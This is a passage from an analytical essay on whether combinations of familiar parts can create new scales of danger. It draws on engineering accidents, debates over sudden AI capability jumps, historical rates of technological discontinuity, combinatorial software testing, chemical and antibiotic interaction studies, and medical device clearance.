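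One problem with Perrow's theory is that it's easy to call a system complex and tightly coupled once it has had an accident. Other researchers have pointed to aircraft carriers, which seem to have both properties but have run for long periods with few serious accidents. If good organisation can prevent most accidents in such systems, complexity and coupling are warning signs but don't make disaster inevitable.

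Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further than Perrow and argues that an accident can happen without any part failing. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors registered this as a landing, and the software shut down the engines while the craft was still above the ground. Sensors of this kind were known to give such signals, and the software followed its instructions. The designers' mistake was in how the parts worked together. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, so testing each part's reliability can't establish it.

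The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in June 1996 is a good test, because its guidance software had already flown successfully on Ariane 4. The software converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a format that could hold nothing larger than 32,767. The number never got that high on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast, and the number passed the limit less than 40 seconds into the flight. The backup guidance unit, which ran the same software, shut down first, and the main unit followed almost immediately. The main computer then treated an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles hard to one side, and the rocket broke up and exploded.

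According to the official inquiry, the calculation had no use on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The engineers had protected some of the software's other conversions against overflow, but not this one, because they judged that the number would stay well within its limit, as it did on Ariane 4.

Putting the old software in the new rocket was a range extension by the definition used here, although it looks like a recombination, because the software received a number outside its tried range. That number exceeded 32,767, the highest harmless value. The engineers extended the range unintentionally, by moving a familiar part into a new system. People who say that recombination is safe as long as every part stays within its tried range would have to know all those ranges, including the ones for values inside the parts, and in practice they often don't.

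Accidents like these are good evidence that familiar parts can cause disasters, but weaker evidence that they can create a new scale of harm. Everyone involved knew that the reactor's radioactive fuel and the rocket's propellant were dangerous. Perrow and Leveson explain how people lose control of a known hazard, but not how a collection of harmless objects could destroy a city.

### "Easy nukes" and the vulnerable world hypothesis

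Bostrom takes the claim that known parts are enough to its extreme by imagining a bomb made of glass, metal and a battery. He presents it as an alternative history. In September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction after reading that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Bostrom asks what would have happened if Szilard had also realised that household objects were enough to make a bomb.

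Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the secret further. The government could close physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would speculate about the reason. It could ban glass, but broken pieces would remain for a long time, and civilisation can hardly do without metal. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and give up electricity, and the authorities execute people for possessing banned materials. In the pessimistic version, society collapses until nobody can put a bomb together, although the survivors still remember how.

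Bostrom uses this story to introduce the *vulnerable world hypothesis*. The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from committing terrible crimes, and the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

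The hypothesis could be true even if nothing catastrophic can be made from household objects. Bostrom also considers weapons that give an advantage to whoever strikes first, and products that each do a little damage but are catastrophic in total. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it's false.

The story about Szilard shows what would follow if such a recipe existed, but it gives no reason to think that one does, and the recipe in the story is physically impossible. There is some evidence about how close real nuclear weapons come to such a recipe. Nielsen estimates that the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000 as electricity, so energy isn't what makes bombs expensive. He also quotes Ted Taylor, a leading American nuclear weapons designer, who believed that plutonium was the only exotic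 thing a crude bomb required. If Taylor was right, the scarcity of one kind of material is most of what separates the real world from "easy nukes". That supports the view that dangerous technology needs something unusual, though a single barrier is less comforting than several would be.

The economist Robin Hanson is sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage over time, whether with bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person acting alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who looked at an index of weapons' theoretical lethality. Sandberg found that lethality rose extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but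 that nuclear weapons and AK-47 rifles were about equally lethal per dollar, and that there was no strong trend in the damage small groups can do. A reader objected that someone who steals a weapon doesn't pay what it cost to build.

Hanson also worries about basing policy on extreme cases. For every unlikely catastrophe that stronger government might prevent, someone can describe another that stronger government might cause, and comparing the two is very hard. This is a reasonable objection to drawing policy from "easy nukes", but it isn't evidence about whether a dangerous recipe exists.

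The lack of a trend is decent evidence that destruction isn't gradually getting easier. It is much weaker evidence against the hypothesis that a single discovery could suddenly make destruction much easier, because the data would look the same until someone made the discovery. But if this hypothesis fits any amount of uneventful history, that history can't support it either, so its proponents need to explain how a specific dangerous combination would work.

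## The case that only knowledge of the mechanism can tell

An uneventful history fits both views, so some people conclude we should spend less time counting past cases and more time asking how the new technology would work. Rob Bensinger argued for this in September 2021, in the online discussion that later prompted the comment about sand in a microwave.

### The superbomb of 1800

Suppose an alien visits Earth in 1800 and truthfully tells someone that totally new physics will one day let people build bombs that can level cities. How likely should this person think it is that the first such bomb will also set fire to the atmosphere, or destroy the Earth in some other way?

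Bensinger was arguing against the view that, because nothing with such a large effect has happened before, AI almost certainly won't suddenly become vastly superhuman. He pointed out that the same reasoning would give a tiny probability that the bomb destroys the Earth, which he thought was clearly wrong. If the bomb doesn't work like gunpowder, its power is a question of physics, and the sizes of past boats and buildings are almost no evidence about it. He allowed that somebody in 1800 might have found valid evidence that the Earth would survive, but only enough to suspect it.

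The sizes of past explosions are more relevant to some ways of destroying the Earth than to others. Blowing the planet apart would take roughly four billion billion times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, so a bomb that can only just destroy a city would almost certainly fall short. But to burn the atmosphere, a bomb would only have to start a reaction that spreads by itself, as a match can start a forest fire. Whether air can sustain such a reaction depends on the air, and nobody in 1800 could have worked that out from a list of earlier explosions.

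Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, preferred to start from a reference class. If 1 in 20 past technologies had a sudden, enormous effect, he would give a new technology about a 5 per cent chance of such an effect, then adjust as he learned more. He compared this to judging a randomly generated claim that a woman called Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. Someone who knows nothing else about her can safely put the chance below 10 per cent, because few people have one. If they learn that she runs a haunted house every Halloween, they should raise their estimate a lot. Whether the claim is true depends only on what is in Alice's home, but the share of other people who have a fake skeleton is still a reasonable starting point.

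Shah agreed that "entirely new physics" is an important detail that should move the estimate away from 5 per cent. Bayes' rule gives the size of the move:

new odds = old odds × (share of technologies with a sudden, enormous effect that used new physics ÷ share of other technologies that did).

A probability of 5 per cent is odds of 1 to 19. If new physics is ten times as common among the technologies with enormous effects as among the rest, the odds become 10 to 19, or about 34 per cent. If it is only twice as common, the probability is about 10 per cent, and if it is fifty times as common, about 72 per cent. To narrow down this ratio from the record, we'd need many past inventions that used new physics, and there are very few. Shah's method is sound, but here the answer depends mostly on that ratio, which nobody can estimate well without knowing the physics.

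Bensinger compared using such general figures to walking into a bookshop and worrying that it won't have your book because most shops don't sell books. The comparison works only if you know you are in a bookshop. The person in 1800 knows the shop is unlike any other, but not what it sells.

Richard Ngo suggested that we could learn about people from history, even if we learn little about physics. For example, history might show that great leaps of insight are rare, or that we usually exaggerate how much new technologies differ from old ones. Bensinger replied that even a little uncertain knowledge of the physics would be more useful. If there were an easy way and a hard way to build the bomb, we might infer from the rarity of such insights which would come first, but not how large either explosion would be. Bensinger seems right about the size of the explosion. Ngo's evidence is better suited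 to questions such as how long a bomb would take to develop, which depend on people as well as physics.

Shah said he agreed with this last reply. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether advanced AI involves anything comparable to new physics, which Shah doubted.

### The trouble with crediting every breakthrough

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, didn't see how he could give the kind of jump Bensinger described more than a 5 per cent chance without doing the same for countless start-ups. Many of them also have a plausible story about a breakthrough that depends on physical facts he doesn't know. He mentioned the investor Peter Thiel, who has made a lot of money but has also backed many companies with big plans for physical technologies. Karnofsky didn't think any of these companies had come close to achieving their plans.

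If 100 start-ups each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance of all of them failing would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. A record of 100 failures would therefore be strong evidence that such claims deserve, on average, a probability much lower than 5 per cent.

This is a good objection to anyone who treats ignorance of physics as a reason to take a claim seriously. A person can say that physics might allow something without knowing anything about the mechanism. The objection is weaker against someone who can say where the energy would come from and what would release it. The bomb story also differs from a sales pitch because the alien is telling the truth, whereas founders who want investment have a reason to exaggerate.

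### How often does progress jump?

Shah's 1 in 20 was only a supposition, but people have tried to estimate the actual rate. In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a forecaster judged whether each of 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list had ever made a sudden jump. The answer was yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. The forecaster judged that 12 of the technologies, or 24 per cent, had made big jumps, including printing, aviation and nuclear technology.

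The forecaster later posted the list under the transcript and said that the rate was much higher than the 5 per cent people kept mentioning. The list has the advantage that Wikipedia's editors probably hadn't chosen the technologies for their jumps. But one person made the judgements, mostly after reading the Wikipedia entries, and the forecaster admitted that someone interested in jumps might see too many of them.

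Shah thought 24 per cent was reasonable for a big jump at some point in a field's history, but he was asking about a jump at the particular point when AI first reaches roughly human-level intelligence. If a field's history had ten stages and the jump was equally likely to come in any of them, 24 per cent would mean 2.4 per cent for each stage. The jump would also have to be far larger than most of those on the list, since in the bomb story the first weapon that can destroy a city destroys the whole Earth. He also questioned some of the entries. Petroleum use rose abruptly, for example, but this happens whenever a better product replaces a worse one, and doesn't show that people suddenly got much better at heating their homes.

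AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the research group last substantially updated in 2020, measures jumps against earlier trends. For a steady trend, the size of a jump in years is

(new value − last value) ÷ past progress per year − years since the last value.

Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and was rising by 2 units a year, and a new invention now takes it to 800. At the old rate, that rise would have taken 100 years. It took 5, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump large if it is at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new value was obviously outside it.

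The group studied 38 trends. It found jumps of at least ten years in 20 of them, large jumps in 15, and jumps that were both large and robust in 12, or 32 per cent. But it looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Ten events produced all of the large, robust jumps, and *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes each of them. The last column of the table below classifies them in the terms used here.

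| Event | What jumped | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Range extension |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of ships | Range extension |
| First and second transatlantic telegraph cables | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | Range extension: a land technology crosses an ocean |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | Range extension in flying distance |
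| George Washington Bridge | Length of a bridge span | Range extension, with a new theory of bridge design |
| Paris Gun | Altitude of a man-made object | Range extension |
| First intercontinental missile | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | Range extension in flying distance |
| Nuclear weapons | Explosive energy per unit of weight | New physical phenomenon |
| A ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | New family of materials |

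Most of these jumps came from taking a known technology further, so progress can be abrupt without an untried dimension. But a jump in performance isn't necessarily dangerous. The pyramid, for example, was no threat to anyone, and only three of the ten events were weapons. Of the 50 technologies on the forecaster's list, nuclear technology is arguably the only one that created a new scale of destruction by itself. If we treat the list as a random sample, 1 case in 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 9 (at 95 per cent confidence). A base rate this imprecise is a reason not to be certain either way, but it supports little beyond that.

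The choice of measure also matters. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts the first nuclear weapons about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. But they seem to have been no cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same energy. In 2014 dollars, producing one more early bomb cost about $17,000 per ton of TNT equivalent, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,000, not counting the other parts of a conventional bomb. Someone tracking only the cost of explosive energy would have seen nothing alarming in 1945. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* sensibly suggests looking for measures that don't change abruptly, because they are easier to forecast, but a smooth measure is reassuring only if the harm depends on it.

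The missile is the best example of what knowledge of a mechanism can add. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown stone. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a stone thrown at 45 degrees with speed *v* travels a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is *v*/√2, so

horizontal speed = √(*gR*/2).

For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 1,600 miles, this comes to roughly 6,900 knots. The fastest recorded aircraft crossing before the missile was at 288 knots. So the first ballistic missile to cross the ocean had to beat the record by a factor of more than 20, and anyone who knew some mechanics could have worked this out beforehand. No one could have predicted it from the history of ships and planes alone. Grace also notes that people could have seen the jump coming by watching rockets improve.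 Both the trend and the mechanism were useful, but people had to understand the mechanism to know which trend to watch.

### Dimensions nobody could have listed

Ballistics was an old subject by the time of the first missile, but forecasters have a much harder problem when nobody yet knows what can vary. A chemist in 1900 listing the ways two lumps of uranium could differ would have included mass, shape, temperature and chemical purity, but couldn't have thought of isotopic purity, because Frederick Soddy didn't introduce the idea of isotopes until 1913.

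If the alien had given this chemist two pieces of uranium made almost entirely of the readily fissile isotope, the chemist might have found that the atomic weight was about 1 per cent too low, and would probably have blamed an impurity or a bad measurement. Otherwise the pieces would have looked like ordinary, pure uranium at room temperature. If they were large enough, putting them together would have started a chain reaction, even though it would have seemed a very dull recombination to the chemist.

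This is a serious problem for the claim that danger needs an untried dimension. If the chemist has to fix the list in advance, the dangerous lumps are inside explored territory, and the claim fails in the case people use to support it. Adding isotopic purity to the list afterwards makes the claim right about uranium, but nobody in 1900 could have used it as a warning. Even if the untried dimension existed before anyone could name it, that doesn't help someone deciding whether to put the two lumps together.

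Adding a dimension after an accident, as with the two products in the bucket, is also very easy. Suppose that a design is entirely ordinary and resembles the 100 before it. On any one measurement, it has a 2 in 101 chance of being the highest or lowest so far, because each of the 101 designs is equally likely to hold either record. If someone checks *d* unrelated measurements, the chance that they find at least one record is

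1 − (99/101)ᵈ.

That is 63 per cent for 50 measurements and 98 per cent for 200. Investigators who take enough measurements after an accident will therefore nearly always find something unprecedented about the design, but they would probably have found it without the accident. One reader of *A prior for technological discontinuities* made the opposite complaint, that with enough hindsight and enough variables even the Industrial Revolution looks continuous.

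A fair test would start with a list of dimensions, fixed beforehand, and the range people had tried on each. People who didn't know the outcomes would then sort harmful and harmless designs into those with an untried dimension and those without. If the claim is right, nearly all of the serious harms should come from the first group, and a clearly larger share of the designs in that group should be harmful than in the second. For historical cases, the sorters could use only what people knew at the time, so the alien's uranium would rightly count against the claim.

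The defender could do better by including rough signs of novelty that don't depend on a theory, such as extraordinary expense or a process nobody has run before. A chemist who knew nothing about isotopes might still have wondered why a government was building enormous factories that took in uranium and produced what seemed to be the same uranium. But these signs would also have raised suspicions about the *Great Eastern*, which was harmless by comparison, and they would miss the two cleaners in a bucket. They seem useful as a reason to investigate, but their absence doesn't show that something is safe.

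### When evidence of safety carries over

Anders Sandberg, whose figures on the lethality of weapons Hanson quoted, wrote the essay *Don't Worry* about a 1940 magazine article that told readers not to fear nuclear chain reactions. He argues that if something hasn't happened under known conditions, we can infer safety elsewhere only if the conditions can't be changed, the result extrapolates smoothly, or the impossibility is relevant to the risk.

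The bowl of sand comes close to meeting the first condition. A 1,000-watt oven running for ten minutes supplies at most 600,000 joules, about the energy in 140 grams of TNT. Unless someone modifies the oven, that limit applies whatever is in the bowl, so any larger explosion would have to get its energy from the sand. Sand is mostly silicon dioxide, which is what remains after silicon burns, so on its own it has no chemical fuel left. Its atomic nuclei could release energy by fusing, but only at temperatures above a billion degrees. This is a much better reason for confidence than a long list of glass furnaces, but nobody in 1800 could have given it.

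Nuclear fission didn't meet the first condition, because engineers could slow down the neutrons that split the atoms, or choose an isotope that fast neutrons can split. As Sandberg puts it, "The natural state is not a reliable indicator of the technical state." It is often hard to know whether a condition can change unless you understand why it matters. For example, someone who had never heard of neutrons couldn't have asked whether engineers could slow them down.

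Smooth extrapolation usually works. Even in trends that AI Impacts chose because they were likely to contain jumps, on average only 1.4 per cent of new data points, or about 1 in 70, were large, robust jumps. That is reliable enough for planning next year's bridges, but a method that fails that often can't by itself justify a claim that the risk of catastrophe is one in a million.

Sandberg illustrates the third condition with AI systems that hallucinate, or state falsehoods as facts. He grants that AI may always do this, but says this wouldn't make it safe, because people also get things wrong and can still be dangerous. Similarly, a proof in 1800 that no fire could burn the atmosphere would have been true and important, but irrelevant to a bomb that didn't work by burning.

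Sandberg joins his three criteria with "or", but relevance seems to be necessary in every case. If the impossible event isn't what would cause the harm, fixed conditions or a smooth trend don't help. Relevance isn't enough by itself unless the event is impossible under all conditions, so a better version would require relevance and at least one of the other two. To check any of this, we need to know something about how the harm would come about, which is the best argument for putting the mechanism first.

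But people can understand a mechanism well and still be wrong about what is possible. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance when cold enough, and in 1957 physicists developed a very successful theory of how they work. According to Grace, physicists understood this theory to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1987, researchers found a ceramic that superconducts at over 90 kelvin. Understanding one mechanism had not ruled out others. It is therefore easier to use a known mechanism to show that something is dangerous than to show that it is safe. To show safety, we need a limit that applies to every mechanism, including those nobody has thought of. The conservation of energy is one such limit, which is why the argument about the oven's 600,000 joules doesn't depend on knowing everything that could happen inside it.

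## How often known parts interact in unexpected ways

Most designers can't rely on a universal limit like the conservation of energy for reassurance, but they can use records of past combinations of known parts to estimate how often the results are surprising. Researchers have counted such surprises in software, chemical mixtures and antibiotics. For medical devices, we can make only a rougher estimate from their history.

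### How many settings have to coincide

*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a medical device that failed only when its altitude adjustment was at 0 metres and its flow was also below 2.2 litres a minute. Richard Kuhn is a computer scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began studying in 1999 how many settings have to coincide before software fails.

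*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and compared them with earlier studies of medical device recalls, a web browser and a web server. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) added network security software and part of an aircraft collision-avoidance system in which researchers had planted the errors. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of settings to trigger them.

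| System | 1 setting | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 | Up to 5 | Up to 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| NASA database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

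No failure in any of the six systems needed more than six settings, and NIST reports it hasn't seen any failure that did. Kuhn's group also looked at 3,045 flaws that let an attacker knock out a computer service. Of these, 93 per cent needed only one condition and none needed more than three.

These results support the coverage argument, which requires each safe trial to be evidence about many similar configurations. Suppose a program has ten on/off settings and its failures never depend on more than three of them. The program has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 configurations. There are 120 ways to choose three settings and 8 ways to set their values, which makes 120 × 8 = 960 combinations to test. Each test covers 120 of these combinations, so a few well-chosen tests can cover them all.

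Kuhn and colleagues give a set of 13 tests that covers every combination of values for any three of the ten on/off settings, but the smallest possible number is 12. The tests with the first setting on must include every combination of values for any two of the other nine settings. A formula in *Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (Choi, Kim and Oh, 2011) shows that five tests can do this for at most four settings, so nine settings need at least six tests. The tests with the first setting off need at least six more. *Covering and radius-covering arrays* (Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues, 2010) confirms that a set of 12 exists and that it is unique apart from reordering and relabelling.

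If a failure can depend on more than three settings, those 12 tests are much less reassuring.

| Settings that must coincide | Combinations of values | Most that 12 tests can cover |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180 | 100% |
| 3 | 960 | 100% |
| 4 | 3,360 | 75% |
| 5 | 8,064 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 13,440 | 19% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 1.2% |

Extra settings don't add many tests. For 20 on/off settings, 18 tests cover every triple, and Hiess and Kampel (2025) proved by computer, in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, that 17 are too few. But these tests are carefully planned. Twelve random tests of the ten-setting program would cover only about 80 per cent of the triples on average. Ordinary use, which isn't planned either, probably covers fewer still, since people tend to leave most settings alone.

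### Are the complicated failures missing from the records?

Error reports underrepresent faults that need many settings, because those faults cause failures less often. Suppose each setting is in its dangerous position one time in ten, independently of the others. A fault that needs two of them causes a failure once in 100 runs, one that needs six once in a million, and one that needs ten once in 10 billion. Even if a program had as many ten-setting faults as two-setting ones, almost all the error reports would come from the two-setting faults.

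Testing and use also remove the easy faults first, so Kuhn and colleagues suggest that the faults left in a finished product may need more settings to trigger. The evidence on this is mixed. In the 2004 comparison, they found to their surprise that failures in finished products were no harder to trigger than failures in software under development. The medical devices were finished products, and 97 per cent of their failures needed at most two settings. However, only 109 of the 342 recalls had enough detail to count the conditions, and the vague reports may well have been about the more complicated failures. Even if they weren't, up to about 2.8 per cent of such failures could need more than four settings, by the rule of three.

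Some evidence doesn't depend on waiting for a failure. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, several studies found that covering every combination of four to six settings caught all the faults that exhaustive testing caught. This is reassuring about those programs, but only small programs can be tested exhaustively. NIST also warns that the method may not find every defect.

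Larger programs contain places where a complicated failure could start. Kuhn's group counted the variables used in each of 7,685 decision points in aircraft software. About 74 per cent of the decision points used a single variable, but 19 decision points used more than six, including one that used 19. A failure at a decision point with 19 variables may not involve all of them, so these counts show only that the limit of six variables isn't a law.

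The number of settings involved in a failure also has little to do with the amount of damage. Kuhn and colleagues count the loss of Ariane 5 as a one-condition failure, because it required only a higher horizontal velocity than on earlier rockets. A single zero in a database field crashed the network of the warship USS *Yorktown* and disabled the ship.

### Mixtures of chemicals

Toxicologists can measure surprises more directly, because they have a standard prediction for what a mixture will do. It is called concentration addition, and it treats each chemical as a stronger or weaker version of the same poison. Let EC_A and EC_B be the concentrations at which each chemical alone has some effect, such as killing half the animals in a test. A mixture with concentrations c_A and c_B should have the same effect when

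c_A/EC_A + c_B/EC_B = 1.

Suppose that 10 milligrams per litre of chemical A kills half the water fleas in a tank, and so does 40 of chemical B. If their effects add, 5 of A with 20 of B should also kill half. If 2 of A with 8 of B is enough, the sum is 2/10 + 8/40 = 0.4, so the mixture is 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as toxic as predicted.

Cedergreen (2014), in *Quantifying Synergy*, reviewed experiments on pesticides, metals and antifouling chemicals, which keep organisms from growing on boats. She counted a mixture as synergistic if it was more than twice as toxic as predicted, since smaller deviations are hard to reproduce. Of the pairs tested, 7 per cent of 194 pesticide pairs and 26 per cent of 103 antifouling pairs were synergistic. For metals she gives 3 per cent of 21 pairs, which can't be exact because one pair would be nearly 5 per cent. The mixtures were rarely more than ten times as toxic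 as predicted.

Among mixtures of more than two chemicals, only 1 of 13 pesticide mixtures was synergistic, compared with 61 per cent of 33 antifouling mixtures. The antifouling results don't fit Cedergreen's expectation that severe interactions become less likely as more chemicals contribute to the toxicity. But those results come from only 14 studies of 20 chemicals, so a few unusual chemicals may be responsible.

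Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2020), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, searched much more widely. Slides from EFSA (2021), the EU's food safety agency, show that the team started with 10,790 papers and kept 1,220 experiments. Like Cedergreen, they counted a deviation as an interaction only if it was at least a factor of two. According to the highlights on Chemycal, a website about chemicals, they re-examined 557 claims that a mixture had departed from additivity. Few of the departures were larger than the differences expected between studies anyway.

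So large surprises seem uncommon in mixtures like these. Researchers often choose a mixture because they suspect synergy, which makes the measured rates too high. But they also tend to use hardy laboratory species, which could hide some of the harm. *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, a 2026 review, describes a continuing debate over how common synergy is at realistic doses. Most reports of synergy involve higher concentrations than people normally encounter, but the review also cites newer evidence of synergy within the range of human exposure.

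Knowing the mechanism helps a lot in predicting which mixtures will be synergistic. Of the 73 synergistic pesticide mixtures in Cedergreen's collection, 69 contained either an azole fungicide or an insecticide that blocks the enzyme cholinesterase. Both groups can interfere with an animal's ability to break down other chemicals. Someone who knew this, including someone who wanted a more toxic mixture, could search a small part of the design space instead of testing pairs at random.

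Even a mixture that behaves exactly as predicted can be dangerous. If ten chemicals are each present at a tenth of the concentration that kills half the fleas, concentration addition predicts that together they will kill half. Each chemical alone at that lower concentration might kill hardly any, and adding up those separate effects would then give far too low a figure. This is an interaction by the definition used for the bucket of cleaners, but Cedergreen doesn't count it as one because she adds up doses instead of effects. Her low rates are therefore reassuring only to someone who has already added up the doses, and she concludes that regulators should worry about these cumulative effects before synergy.

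### Drugs that interact only in threes

People would have far fewer combinations to test if tests of every pair could predict what larger combinations do. Tekin, White and colleagues (2018) checked whether they can, using antibiotics, in *Prevalence and patterns of higher-order drug interactions in Escherichia coli*. They grew the gut bacterium with combinations drawn from eight antibiotics, each at three doses. They tested 251 combinations of two drugs, 1,512 of three, 5,670 of four and 13,608 of five.

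Their baseline assumes that drugs act independently. If each of three drugs alone cuts growth to 80 per cent of normal, any two should cut it to 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent, and all three to about 51 per cent. When pairs do interact, the prediction has to include their measured effects. If w_A is the growth with drug A alone, w_AB the growth with A and B, and so on, the prediction for three drugs is

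w_A·w_BC + w_B·w_AC + w_C·w_AB − 2·w_A·w_B·w_C.

Suppose A and B together cut growth to 20 per cent instead of 64, while the other pairs behave independently. The formula then gives 16 per cent for all three. That result would surprise someone who had tested only single drugs, but not someone who had tested the pairs. If every pair had given 64 per cent and all three together gave 10 per cent, nobody could have predicted it from the pairs. Tekin and colleagues call this second kind of effect emergent.

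They found that interactions became more common as they added drugs. Their university, UCLA, announced that 1,676 of the four-drug combinations (about 30 per cent) and 6,443 of the five-drug combinations (about 47 per cent) had worked better than expected. But the emergent effects increasingly made the full combination weaker than expected from its smaller subsets. If the bacteria stood for something we wanted to protect, these emergent effects would mostly have reduced the harm, while much of the harm would have come from interactions inherited from smaller combinations.

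In contrast, an earlier study by Wood, Nishida and colleagues (2012), *Mechanism-independent method for predicting response to multidrug combinations in bacteria*, found that the effects of pairs were enough to predict those of larger combinations for a wide range of drugs. The two studies used different methods, so both may be right, but their disagreement means that testing every pair isn't a safe general rule.

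We also can't compare Tekin and colleagues' 47 per cent directly with Cedergreen's 7 per cent. Cedergreen measured how much of a mixture was needed for a given effect, and ignored differences smaller than twofold. Tekin and colleagues measured growth at fixed doses, and chose drugs that all attack the same bacterium. The rate of interaction depends so heavily on the cut-off and the choice of parts that there is probably no useful figure for known parts in general.

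### Medical devices and their ancestors

US law allows something close to the coverage argument for medical devices. Under a procedure called 510(k), a manufacturer can sell a new device after showing the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. The new device must have the same intended use. It can have different technical features if they don't raise different questions of safety and the manufacturer shows that it is as safe and effective as the old one. Manufacturers can often do this without a clinical trial. The older device may itself have been cleared because it was similar to an even older one.

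Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013), in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, traced this chain for the DePuy ASR, an artificial hip with a metal ball in a metal cup, through 95 earlier devices going back more than five decades. The oldest included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many had to be replaced. The FDA had cleared the ASR without a clinical trial.

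DePuy recalled the ASR in August 2010, after about 93,000 patients worldwide had received one. Data from the joint replacement registry for England and Wales showed that surgeons had replaced about 13 per cent of the total hip version within five years, and about 12 per cent of a version that resurfaces the patient's own bone. The British benchmark at the time was no more than 10 per cent in ten years. In 2013, *The New York Times* reported that an internal analysis by DePuy's parent company, Johnson & Johnson, had put the five-year failure rate at nearly 40 per cent.

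The cup was shallower than half a sphere. If a surgeon fitted it at a steep angle, the ball could press against the rim and shed metal particles into the surrounding tissue. Metal cups, large metal balls and imperfect fitting angles were all familiar, but this cup was less tolerant of a steep angle than a deeper one. Someone who compared each part with earlier versions could easily have missed this.

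A chain of similar devices can also drift a long way. If some measurement grows by 2 per cent from each device to the next, it doubles after 35 steps (1.02³⁵ ≈ 2). This is only an illustration, because the ASR's ancestry is a branching tree. But the legal test compares a device with its chosen predecessors, not with every earlier device in the chain. It also allows comparison with a device that later turned out badly, as long as the FDA or a court hasn't formally removed it from the market for that reason.

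People studied the ASR because it failed, so we can't use it to estimate how often clearance by similarity goes wrong. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, counted 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in which the FDA saw a serious risk to health or life. In 80 of them, the device had been cleared through 510(k). The FDA cleared roughly 3,000 devices a year this way, so those 80 would be about 0.5 per cent of five years' clearances. The estimate is crude because some of the devices were older and some recalls were for manufacturing faults. It suggests that clearance by similarity usually works, though it has failed some patients.

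### Measuring whether a design is in tried territory

The coverage argument would be easier to apply if we could measure whether a new configuration lies among the ones people have tried. One way is to treat each past configuration as a point and draw the *convex hull*, the smallest shape without dents or holes that contains them all. On a flat map, it is the outline of an elastic band stretched around pins. A new point x lies inside or on the edge if it is a weighted average of the old ones:

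x = λ₁x₁ + λ₂x₂ + ... + λₙxₙ, where no weight λ is negative and the weights add up to 1.

The household with two cleaning products had tried using neither, a full dose of the first alone, and a full dose of the second alone. If the doses are coordinates, these are the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their hull is a triangle. The dangerous mixture, (1, 1), lies outside the triangle although each dose is within its tried range, so checking the hull would catch this mixture but checking each range separately would not. However, checking the hull would miss a mixture of half a dose of each, (½, ½), which lies on the edge of the triangle and also gives off toxic gas.

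The hull doesn't help when settings are on/off, because every untested configuration lies outside it. Each configuration of ten such settings is a corner of a ten-dimensional cube, and no corner is a weighted average of other corners. Someone could test 1,023 of the 1,024 configurations, and the last one would still be outside the hull.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, show that smoothly varying dimensions have a similar problem. They rely on a theorem about points scattered evenly through a ball with *d* dimensions. When *d* is large, a new point will almost certainly fall outside the hull of the old ones unless there are more than about

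2^(*d*/2)/*d*

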